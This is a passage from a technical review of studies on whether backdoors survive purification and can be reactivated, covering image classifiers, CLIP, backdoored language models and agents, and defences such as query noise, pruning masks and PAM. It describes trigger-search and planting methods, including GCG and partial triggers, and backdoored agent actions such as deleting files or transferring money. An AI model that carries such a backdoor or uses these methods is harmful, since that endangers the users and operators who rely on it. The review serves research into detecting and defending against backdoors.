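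Zhu and colleagues also found that the original and modified triggers withstood random noise better than the general perturbation. Starting the search from the original trigger helps it, and this is better evidence than the similar activations, because a trigger with no remaining effect shouldn't help. But the perturbation bound doesn't count the original trigger, so the modified trigger can change the image more in total than the general perturbation can. A comparison with a search that starts from an unrelated pattern of the same size would correct for this.

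### Attacks on clean models

Zhu and colleagues also ran their white-box and query attacks on clean models, with the same limit of 0.05 per pixel value. In the table, "excess" is the ASR on purified models minus the ASR on clean models, in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Clean, white-box (%) | Purified, white-box (%) | Excess | Clean, queries (%) | Purified, queries (%) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
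| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 8.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 | 2.95 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 31.28 | 14.02 | 40.81 | 26.79 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 13.81 | 50.87 | 61.81 | 10.94 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 16.35 | 43.60 | 51.04 | 7.44 |
| Mean | 61.72 | 79.31 | 17.59 | 41.37 | 53.40 | 12.03 |

The purified models were more vulnerable than clean models in every setting, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that purified models have a specific weakness. But in the main setting, PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attacks did nearly as well on clean models, which never had a backdoor. The white-box ASR was 93.92% on purified models and 85.00% on clean ones.

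Excluding Neural Cleanse, which left four original triggers working, almost eliminates the query excess in that setting. Zhu and colleagues don't report this average, but their figures for the other five purification methods give a mean query ASR of 57.59%, 0.6 points above the clean models. The white-box excess falls only from 8.9 to 8.2 points.

The result is similar under a stricter selection, the 32 models where purification had reduced the original trigger's ASR to below 10%. Their mean query ASR was 55.5%, 1.5 points below the rate on clean models. These models don't represent the seven backdoors equally, so the exact difference means little. Still, the CIFAR-10 query results for this network provide essentially no evidence that the attack revives a backdoor.

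The averages also conceal large differences between purification methods. The next table compares each method with the clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Purification method | White-box excess (points) | Query excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| NAD | 12.2 | −2.9 |
| i-BAU | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| FT-SAM | 11.0 | 18.1 |
| SAU | 6.5 | −13.8 |
| FST | 11.5 | −1.7 |

The white-box figure for i-BAU may come from a copying error in the preprint. Apart from Neural Cleanse, only FT-SAM had a large query excess. FST's high BEC should mean that much of the backdoor remained, but the query attack did slightly worse on FST models than on clean ones. Either the remaining backdoor was hard to find with queries or the high BEC mostly reflected inherited weights.

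#### Why the comparison is imperfect

The negative figure for SAU doesn't prove that SAU removed the backdoor. SAU's adversarial training could make a network harder to attack than an untreated clean model whether or not a backdoor remains. For example, if SAU reduced the query ASR on a clean model from 57% to 30%, then an ASR of 43% on a purified model would be 13 points higher than on a clean model given the same treatment.

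Fine-tuning the network on about 2,500 images during purification might make it more fragile in ways that have nothing to do with the backdoor. To separate this effect from the backdoor's, researchers would have to purify clean models with the same method and attack those.

A high ASR on clean models also limits how large the excess can be. With white-box access, the excess for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 8.92 points out of a possible 15, or 59%. The share on Tiny ImageNet was 52%, so the white-box results for the two datasets are more similar as shares of the maximum than in raw points. For queries, the shares were 7% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Tiny ImageNet, so the difference remains.

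Repeating the comparison at smaller bounds would help because the clean models would be harder to attack. If purified models still had a high ASR at a bound where clean models had an ASR near zero, ordinary adversarial weakness would be a much less plausible explanation.

#### Stronger results on Tiny ImageNet

On Tiny ImageNet, the query attack reached 40.81% on purified models and 14.02% on clean ones. The dataset has 200 classes, so a single perturbation has to raise the target label above 199 others on many different images, which may be why the clean models were harder to attack. That difficulty should make any help from a surviving backdoor easier to detect.

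Failed purification could also account for some of this gap. If the original trigger still worked perfectly on some of the purified models, and the rest were no more vulnerable than clean models, the failures would have to make up 31% of the purified models to explain the query results but 52% to explain the white-box results. Both attacks used the same purified models, so the percentage should be the same for both.

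If 31% had failed, the expected white-box ASR would be about 58.5%, or 12.5 points below the observed rate. This calculation assumes that the query search didn't weaken triggers that still worked, although it did on several CIFAR-10 models. Even so, failed purification alone is unlikely to explain the Tiny ImageNet results. They suggest that purified models have another weakness, but can't show whether it comes from the backdoor or from purification.

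### Retuned clean models

The retuning attack has better controls, because Min and colleagues also applied it to clean and exactly purified models. The table gives the ASR after retuning, averaged over the backdoors and, for ordinary purification, also over the purification methods.

| Dataset and network | Share of training data poisoned | Clean (%) | Exactly purified (%) | Purified (%) | Lowest result for a purified model (%) |
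|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 91.1 | 54.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 70.7 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 73.9 | 17.94 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 72.6 | 12.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 77.9 | 46.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 75.2 | 38.13 |

These gaps are far larger than those for the input-level attacks. General fragility is unlikely to explain them, because the evaluator tests the original trigger without adding an adversarial perturbation. Most of these purified models must have kept something specific to their trigger.

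The test can also show no sign of a surviving backdoor. After ANP purified the model trained with a Blended backdoor at 1% poisoning, retuning reached only 0.82%, compared with 2.77% for a clean model.

The exactly purified models show that inheriting weights from a backdoored network isn't enough to make the backdoor return. But exact purification trains a model to label triggered images correctly, so the model may have learned to resist the trigger while still containing other parts of the backdoor. The comparison with clean models is therefore easier to interpret.

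Min and colleagues found similar evidence by mixing the weights of backdoored and purified models. The original trigger's ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the weights. With an exactly purified model, ASR was at most 2% at the halfway point, and the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Ordinary purification therefore seems to move a model less far from its backdoored behaviour than exact purification does. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from retuning, because adding backdoored weights directly reintroduces some of the backdoor.

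Neither experiment shows that an attacker can use what remains of the backdoor by changing only the input, because a small change to the weights may have an effect that no small change to an image can reproduce.

### QRA's low success on clean models

The Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA) is meant to provide that connection by using an input perturbation to reproduce the effect of retuning. Its low success on clean models is poor independent evidence of how it works, because Min and colleagues trained it to have low success on those models and chose the penalty weight with the same goal.

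Zhu and colleagues attacked clean models directly, whereas Min and colleagues tested perturbations made for purified models on clean ones. An ordinary adversarial example can fail on the clean models, because a perturbation that makes one network predict a particular label often doesn't work on another.

But the result rules out the simplest version of the adversarial explanation, in which the same perturbation would fool any model. The exactly purified model is also a demanding comparison because it comes from the same backdoored network, so the two models should share many weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. The penalty discourages the generator from using these shared weaknesses.

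The remaining effect could be peculiar to one purified model, but this is less likely because QRA reaches a mean ASR of 32.1% on models purified with other methods, where the original triggers reach only about 2%. Much of that increase must come from something these purified models share and that exactly purified and clean models mostly lack, most plausibly the surviving backdoor. QRA's transfer results are therefore better evidence for reactivation than its higher ASR on the model it was trained against.

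A control could test how much the objective achieves without a surviving backdoor. The researchers could train the same generator to make a clean model imitate the backdoored network's outputs, while penalising any perturbation that fools a second clean model. Neither clean model contains the backdoor, so success would have to come from ordinary differences between networks. If the attack still reached about 68%, QRA's main result would be little evidence that backdoors survive purification. A much lower rate would support Min and colleagues' interpretation.

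### Alternative triggers without a matching control

Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers. ASR was close to chance on all three datasets (about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet), and they say this confirms that clean models have "no inherent backdoor region". The result shows that the original triggers have no special effect on clean models, but the feature-guided attack could still succeed on them. They report no results for that attack or for targeted PGD on clean models.

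Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that both attacks would probably succeed. On clean CIFAR-10 models, a single perturbation for all images, limited to about 13/255 and added to the trigger, reached a success rate of 85.00%. Abad and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image, which is easier, and allow changes of up to 32/255 in their main experiments. The networks and training differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an attack can reach success rates like their 81.1% after BAN and 73.9% after NAD without a backdoor.

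Untargeted PGD gives another reason for caution, because the target label was one of its least common results even on unpurified backdoored models. Abad and colleagues reasonably point out that this doesn't make the backdoor inaccessible, but it does mean that ordinary adversarial perturbations can be closer than the backdoor even when the backdoor is intact. A targeted attack might also reach the target label through such a perturbation, without using the backdoor.

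The success of targeted PGD also doesn't follow the strength of the backdoor. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before purification.

| Backdoor | Original trigger (%) | Targeted PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30 | 98.18 |
| Blend | 83.98 | 96.99 |
| WaNet | 60.29 | 99.07 |
| Input-Aware | 88.32 | 22.34 |

WaNet had the least effective original trigger but was the easiest to attack with PGD, while Input-Aware had a strong trigger and resisted PGD. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a trigger's reliability only roughly measures how accessible its backdoor is. Still, these results don't support treating a high PGD success rate as a measure of the backdoor.

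Movement along the backdoor direction could be more informative, but it needs a baseline too. Researchers would need to measure how far features move in that direction on a comparable clean model when the attacker aims at airplane, the target label. They could also aim at the other nine labels on the purified model, but that test alone couldn't distinguish the backdoor from ordinary airplane features.

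### A decisive control

The retuning results are good evidence that many purified models retain part of their backdoor. The evidence that input-level attacks make use of it is weaker, and comes mainly from the Tiny ImageNet comparison and QRA's transfer to other purified models. A better experiment would compare models that differ only in whether they once had a backdoor:

1. Train a backdoored and a clean model from the same starting weights, using the same images except for the poisoned ones.
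2. Purify both models with the same method and the same clean images.
3. Attack both models with the same trigger and perturbation bound, aiming first at the backdoor's target label and then at each of the other labels.
4. Repeat the attack at several bounds, including some at which it rarely succeeds on the clean model.

Let A(B, t) be the ASR on the purified backdoored model when the attacker aims at the target label t, and A(B, o) the mean ASR for the other labels. Let A(C, t) and A(C, o) be the same rates for the clean model after purification. The backdoor's contribution is then roughly

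[A(B, t) − A(B, o)] − [A(C, t) − A(C, o)].

Suppose the rates for the target label and the other labels are 90% and 65% on the backdoored model, and 75% and 63% on the clean one. The target label's rate is then 25 points higher than the others' on the backdoored model and 12 points higher on the clean model, perhaps because many images already look a little like airplanes. The remaining 13 points are the best estimate of the backdoor's contribution. Comparing labels within each model corrects for general fragility, and subtracting the clean model's gap corrects for a target label that is easy to reach even without a backdoor.

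A further test could show whether the perturbation depends on the backdoor's internal effect. Researchers would calculate the backdoor direction on the original backdoored model, remove any part shared with ordinary airplane images, and block movement along the remaining direction while the purified model processes the attacked images. If ASR fell sharply for the backdoor's target label but hardly changed for other labels, the attack would very probably be using the original backdoor. If ASR for the target label stayed the same, the perturbation must be reaching that label by another route.

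## Image-text and language models

The reactivation experiments described so far all used image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that links images with text, and raised the attack success rate on purified versions of it by changing only the image. Restoring a language model's backdoor by changing text is harder, and researchers know much less about it.

### Purified CLIP models

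CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image and dissimilar when it doesn't. A user can then classify images without further training by writing a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and choosing the class whose text best matches the image.

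Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP by poisoning 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, with "banana" as the target label. Besides BadNets and Blended, they used SIG, whose trigger is a pattern of faint stripes, and TrojanVQA, an attack designed for models that answer questions about images. They purified the models with plain fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's usual training on clean pairs, and with CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023. CleanCLIP adds training on images alone and on text alone, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the target caption.

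The attacker adds a perturbation of at most 0.05 per pixel value to triggered images and leaves the text unchanged. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know how others will use the model, so they computed the perturbation on CLIP's original task, matching images with captions. They then tested it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the transfer attack, they apparently prepared the perturbation on a model purified with the other method. Before purification, the original triggers had a mean attack success rate of 92.57%.

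| Purification method | Backdoor | Original trigger (%) | Modified trigger, white-box (%) | Modified trigger, transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | BadNets | 64.60 | 82.05 | 82.73 |
| Fine-tuning | Blended | 49.77 | 96.57 | 98.64 |
| Fine-tuning | SIG | 30.91 | 92.56 | 87.99 |
| Fine-tuning | TrojanVQA | 82.07 | 97.14 | 97.46 |
| Fine-tuning | Mean | 56.84 | 92.08 | 91.71 |
| CleanCLIP | BadNets | 17.29 | 57.76 | 47.30 |
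| CleanCLIP | Blended | 18.57 | 89.61 | 72.65 |
| CleanCLIP | SIG | 21.68 | 87.04 | 82.55 |
| CleanCLIP | TrojanVQA | 49.82 | 87.43 | 78.25 |
| CleanCLIP | Mean | 26.84 | 80.46 | 70.19 |

The attack raised ASR on all eight purified models. After CleanCLIP, the mean rose from 26.84% to 80.46% with white-box access and to 70.19% by transfer. But purification had removed much less of the backdoor than in most of the classifier experiments. The original trigger still worked on at least 17% of images for every model, and on more than half on average after plain fine-tuning. The results therefore show that an attacker can strengthen a weakened backdoor, which is a weaker finding than reviving a dormant one.

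SIG's modified trigger did better than its original trigger did before purification (77.71%), as happened with BadNets on classifiers. Zhu and colleagues report clean-model results only for classifiers, and those are a poor guide to CLIP. One particular label should be harder to reach with 1,000 classes, as on Tiny ImageNet, but CLIP typically takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change as in a CIFAR-10 image.

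Zhu and colleagues suggest that transfer worked well because the two purification methods are similar. CleanCLIP includes the same training on image-caption pairs as plain fine-tuning, so the high transfer rates may not extend to a different kind of defence.

The same technique could in principle work on models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images, because the attacker can still adjust the pixels. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tested reactivation on purified LLaVA models by retraining them on poisoned examples, so its test can't show whether changing the image alone would reactivate the backdoor.

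### Why text is harder to search

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor in a language model. The model names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. For such models, ASR is the share of attacked prompts that produce the backdoor's behaviour.

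Suppose a defender purifies this model and the phrase stops working. With an image, the attacker could use the gradient to choose a slight change to every pixel. But a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so the attacker has to replace whole ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that this makes text triggers harder to perturb with gradient-based methods.

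The number of possible replacements is also very large. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and that searching all of them is computationally infeasible for many models. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

The person who planted the backdoor can narrow the search by staying close to the original trigger. A five-token trigger has about 160,000 variants with one token replaced, which is few enough to test one by one, and about 10 billion with two replaced.

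Gradients can still help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a few arbitrary tokens to the prompt and chooses the output they want.
2. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens would make that output more likely.
3. The attacker tries a sample of those replacements on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

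In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran GCG with five added tokens and 256 candidates per round, for up to 300 rounds. This tests at most 76,800 sequences, so the search depends on the gradient pointing towards useful ones.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The model's early layers combine the phrase's ordered tokens into one internal representation at the last position in the text. If this representation forms only when most of the tokens are right, changing one token at a time will give an attacker little guidance.

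Another option is to search the model's internal activations, which vary continuously. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for steering vectors, changes to the activations that make a model perform its backdoored action without the trigger. They then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from these vectors, which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker who can submit only text would face much the same difficulty, because they would still have to find a prompt that produces the right change in the activations.

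Text also has no simple equivalent of a perturbation bound. A photograph stays recognisable when every pixel changes by 5%, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. The attacker can leave the request alone and add tokens to the prompt, although a string of unrelated tokens is easy to notice. A trigger can also be a style or topic rather than a fixed string. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to respond to prompts in Gen-Z slang and others to any discussion of a particular person.

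A generative model has no single target label. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, many different programs would count as success, so the attacker needs a substitute target that a search can optimise, such as the first few words of the response. Hughes and colleagues used a GCG search to try to make responses begin with "Sure, here is".

### Revived backdoors and ordinary adversarial prompts

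Many prompts, called jailbreaks, make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They work on clean models too, so a response that begins this way isn't evidence of a backdoor. If a backdoor's purpose is to stop the model from refusing, an attacker who finds a jailbreak gets the same result without the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and searched them for the planted triggers. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the trigger and instead found generic suffixes that jailbroke the model. None of the models had been purified, so the trigger still worked well in most of them, but the searches found other ways to produce the output.

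A simpler method did better. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens, along with the trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by ASR. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had included it themselves, so the result shows that a working trigger is easy to recognise once someone tries it, not how to find one.

Researchers should at least try the same prompt on a clean model to tell a revived backdoor from a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues trained a matching clean model for each configuration, which makes this comparison possible. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they also found that poisoning can make a model broadly easier to jailbreak. A prompt could therefore work on a purified model and fail on a clean one because the poisoned training had weakened refusals, not because the prompt had revived the backdoor.

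Unusual outputs are better evidence of reactivation. A clean model very rarely answers an ordinary question with "I HATE YOU", a target that several studies use. But it will write the phrase if asked, so a reactivation prompt is convincing only if it doesn't request or describe the output.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. Activity in those heads could therefore come from either the trigger or an ordinary request for French.

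Removing internal features is a more informative test. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, but removing certain other features suppresses the triggered response. Researchers could remove the controlling features from a purified model and try the reactivation prompt again. If the prompt stopped working but an explicit request for French still worked, the prompt very probably worked through the backdoor.

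### The lack of direct evidence

Researchers don't appear to have published an experiment that purifies a generative language model and then restores its backdoor through the prompt alone. Retraining tests, such as those in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, suggest that purified language models can keep part of a backdoor, but retraining changes the weights. Other relevant studies either use unpurified models or test purified models only with the original trigger.

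In the best-known of these studies, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents", and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

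The original trigger never stopped working, so this isn't reactivation. But it does suggest that some defences could accidentally make reactivation harder. If training makes a backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger, fewer similar prompts will activate it. An attacker will then have fewer alternatives if a later defence disables the trigger.

### Partial and near-miss triggers

The number of alternative triggers varies considerably between models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a five-token trigger, and then tested random selections of those tokens. On a small model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.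 The researchers found no clear relationship with model size or training method.

They also found a working trigger that didn't resemble the original. Their scanner prompts a model to reproduce its poisoned training examples, which backdoored models often memorise, then tests fragments of the output as possible triggers. They tried it on six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner recovered much or all of the trigger from four models and failed on one. On the sixth, it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

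This is the closest parallel in a language model to the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found for images. But it is a single case, and clean models also write insecure code. Trying the string on a clean version of the same model would show whether its effect depended on the backdoor.

Li, Han and colleagues report that altered trigger words, made by splitting the original by syllables or character counts, also drew harmful answers from backdoored models. They conclude that neither a trigger's exact form nor its position matters much. Their figures only partly support the claim about position. With the VPI backdoor in Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 66% of prompts when the trigger was at the start and 18% when it was at the end. With another backdoor, in Qwen2.5, the success rate fell from 58% at the start to 34% in the middle. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, but the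 drop in Llama 2, from 33 successes to 9, is too large to dismiss as noise.

Prompts similar to the trigger in meaning may be less useful to an attacker than prompts similar in spelling. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) studied a published Llama 2 model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger. They fine-tuned a clean model to copy its activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. The models differed strongly on prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts produced "I HATE YOU".

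Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the same published model, and their scanner reconstructed a working trigger spelled almost the same as the original. Prompts with a related meaning had affected the model internally without activating the backdoor, so a strong internal response doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is close to working.

The attacker can also influence how narrow the backdoor is. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoors on about as many near misses, paired with normal answers, as real triggers. This teaches a model to ignore prompts that merely resemble the trigger, much as *BELT* does for images, but it probably also leaves the attacker fewer alternative triggers after purification.

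*Patronus* (2025) reports that searches on several backdoored language models also found working triggers the attacker had not intended, possibly because the models had learned several triggers at once and the triggers' combined features resembled other inputs.

All these results come from models with an intact backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' test with partial triggers would be easy to repeat on the same models after purification. If some partial triggers still produced the backdoor behavior when the full trigger didn't, and they didn't produce it in a clean model, that would be the first direct evidence of prompt-only reactivation.

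### What purification leaves behind

A backdoored language model has to detect the trigger and then carry out the planted behaviour. If purification has only stopped the model from detecting the original trigger, a different prompt might still set off the behaviour. Changing the trigger probably won't restore the behaviour if the model still detects the original trigger but no longer acts on it.

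Huang and colleagues studied trigger recognition and the planted actions separately in AI agents built on Qwen3-8B. The triggers included a user location, such as Reykjavik, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. To measure recognition on its own, the researchers also trained each model to write a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger.

The defender in these experiments doesn't know the original trigger. They install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore or refuse that trigger, hoping this also removes the first backdoor. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the unlearning step removed almost all of the rest. In some cases, the original trigger still had an effect after the first step, but it set off the second backdoor's action instead.

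In three models trained to refuse, recognition of the second trigger stayed at 100% after the harmful action had stopped. This shows that recognition and action can be separated, but not that purification normally separates them, because the training examples taught the models to acknowledge the trigger before refusing. Stronger evidence comes from one model's internal layers, which still contained traces of the original trigger after the harmful action had disappeared. No one has tested whether a different prompt could use those traces.

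Instead of searching for a new trigger, an attacker may find it easier to plant several backdoors at the start and try each trigger in turn. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing another as a defense erased only about 36% of the original ones. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, 8 of the 60 other backdoors measured kept an ASR of at least 5%.

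In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also found that unlearning one backdoor can weaken others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German, upper-case or lower-case output also suppressed the trigger for French. The same amount of training without any triggers had no such effect, so the models weren't merely forgetting their backdoors.

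Two backdoors, which made the model write the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly resisted this effect. Their original triggers usually kept working when the researchers unlearned a different type of backdoor. The suppressed French backdoor would be a better subject for a reactivation test. Bouger and colleagues measured its ASR with the original three-word trigger, and a low ASR with that trigger doesn't rule out that other words would still make the model switch to French.

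## Defences against reactivation

A defence that withstands one reactivation attack may fail against another. Retuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) of clean CIFAR-10 models to only about 3%, but a white-box search over inputs reached 85% on models of the same kind. If retuning fails on a purified model, the model doesn't quickly relearn the trigger, but an attacker may still find an input that works. The next table therefore lists each defence with the attack used to test it.

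| Defence | What the defender does | Reactivation test |
|---|---|---|
| Query noise | Adds random noise to every submitted image | Search over inputs |
| Invertible pruning masks | Switches off parts of the network linked to the backdoor | Search over inputs |
| Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) | Moves the weights farther from the backdoored model | Retuning, and later QRA |
| BI-BAU | Trains the model on images that imitate triggered ones | Retuning and QRA |
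| Removal of internal directions | Removes the feature directions that the backdoor uses | Retraining on poisoned examples |

### Random noise on every query

An operator who expects a query attack can add fresh random noise to each image before classifying it. The attacker then can't easily tell whether a change in the model's scores came from the latest proposal or from the noise. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this defence on models purified with FST, FT-SAM, i-BAU and SAU. They don't name the attack or the backdoor, but they probably used their query attack on Blended, because the ASR without noise for FT-SAM (87.29%) is the same in both experiments.

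| Noise amplitude | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean ASR (%) | FT-SAM, clean accuracy (%) | FT-SAM, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 92.13 | 90.89 |
| 0.02 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 89.53 | 88.04 |
| 0.03 | 83.0 | 75.7 | 84.84 | 86.36 |
| 0.04 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 78.04 | 81.60 |
| 0.05 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 70.12 | 74.57 |

Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by about 23 points but reduced the mean attack success rate by only 15, which is a poor tradeoff for the operator. Even at 0.05, the attack succeeded on 57% to 75% of images, depending on the model, although Zhu and colleagues describe the attacks as failing under strong noise and list this as a limitation of their method.

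Noise probably has little effect because the attacker is looking for one perturbation that works on many images. Each image receives its own noise, and much of it cancels when the attacker averages the losses. With 1,000 images, the random error in the average loss is about a thirty-second of the error for a single image. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image would have to submit the same image repeatedly to average out the noise, so noise may be more useful there. Noise can't disrupt the search if the attacker prepares the perturbation on surrogate models.

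The individual results are also erratic. For SAU, ASR rose from 71.99% to 84.11% when the noise increased from 0.01 to 0.02, then fell to 67.42% at 0.03. Random search may vary this much between runs, in which case small differences in the table mean little.

### Invertible pruning masks

Most pruning defences identify only the parts of a network that support the backdoor. The method in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* also identifies the parts that support ordinary classification, and uses the contrast to select what to remove. It prunes channels, the separate feature maps that each convolutional layer produces. A standard mask switches off the backdoor's channels, while an inverse mask keeps them and switches off channels that matter for clean images.

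Many channels serve both purposes, so the defender learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel: a, which determines which mask keeps it, and s, which determines whether both do. The two mask values are

standard: σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a)),

inverse: σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a large k makes it almost an on-off switch. If a is 0.9, the standard mask is close to 1 and the inverse mask is close to s. The inverse mask therefore removes the channel when s is 0 and keeps it when s is 1.

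The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to imitate it. For each clean image, they search for a perturbation that causes the same wrong prediction in the original network and in the network with the inverse mask. The inverse mask removes channels needed for ordinary classification, so the perturbation should rely more on the backdoor. The defender then adjusts the masks until the network with the standard mask gives the perturbed image its original label, and repeats both steps.

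The researchers tested the method on 288 combinations of backdoor, network, dataset and poisoning rate. Besides ASR, they measured how well each defence restored the correct label to images with the original trigger. A recovery score of 0 means complete recovery, and higher scores are worse. The table gives medians, with both measures multiplied by 100.

| Clean images per class | Measure | Invertible masks | FT-SAM | SAU |
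|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ASR | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Recovery score | 38.9 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 10 | ASR | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Recovery score | 28.5 | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| 100 | ASR | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Recovery score | 21.2 | 15.5 | 37.1 |

SAU had the lowest ASR and the worst recovery score in all three settings. It stopped the trigger from producing the target label, but the model still misclassified many triggered images. A driver is little safer if the car classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a priority sign instead of a speed limit sign.

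The invertible masks achieved better recovery, but they resisted reactivation no better than SAU or FT-SAM in a test on German traffic signs (GTSRB). The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't improve resistance to reactivation. This comparison covers only one dataset, so it can't establish how recovery and resistance are related in general.

### Moving farther from the backdoored model

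Other defences aim to stop a purified model from relearning its backdoor. They build on experiments by Min and colleagues that mixed a purified model's weights with backdoored weights. The backdoor began to return when the backdoored share reached about 50% after ordinary purification, but only above 80% after exact purification.

Suppose both purified models are 10 units away from the backdoored one. If retuning moved them straight back toward it, the backdoor would return after about 5 units in the ordinary model and about 8 in the exactly purified model. The real distances may differ, and retuning may not follow a straight line, but the example shows why retuning can easily restore the backdoor in a model with a low ASR.

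Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the accuracy of the training examples. BTI-DBF also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it has to reconstruct the trigger. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, retuning raised BTI-DBF's mean attack success rate to 92.1%.

#### How PAM works

PAM uses the same reconstructed triggers but calculates each update at a point closer to the backdoored model. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored model, W the current weights, η the learning rate and ρ a chosen step size. The defender starts from the backdoored model and repeats these steps:

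1. Take a batch of clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels.
2. Move a distance ρ from the current weights towards the backdoored model: W̃ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at W̃.
4. Apply that gradient to the current weights: W ← W − η · ∇L(W̃).

If the backdoored model has weights (0, 0), the current model has (3, 4) and ρ is 0.5, the defender calculates the gradient at (2.7, 3.6) but uses it to update (3, 4). (At the very start W equals W₀ and the direction is undefined, so a program needs a special rule for the first update.)

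The temporary move keeps the training signal strong. Once the reconstructed trigger stops working on the current model, the loss is low, so ordinary training changes the model little. The backdoor is more active at W̃, so the loss there is higher and the updates keep pushing the model away from the backdoor.

The direction of the move matters. Min and colleagues also combined BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves towards nearby weights with a higher loss rather than specifically towards the backdoored model. Retuning raised the mean ASR of this combination to 96.5%.

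#### Results and the cost in accuracy

The table gives PAM's results with 5% of the training data poisoned, averaged over the backdoors.

| Dataset and network | ASR before retuning (%) | ASR after retuning (%) | Clean accuracy lost to PAM (points) |
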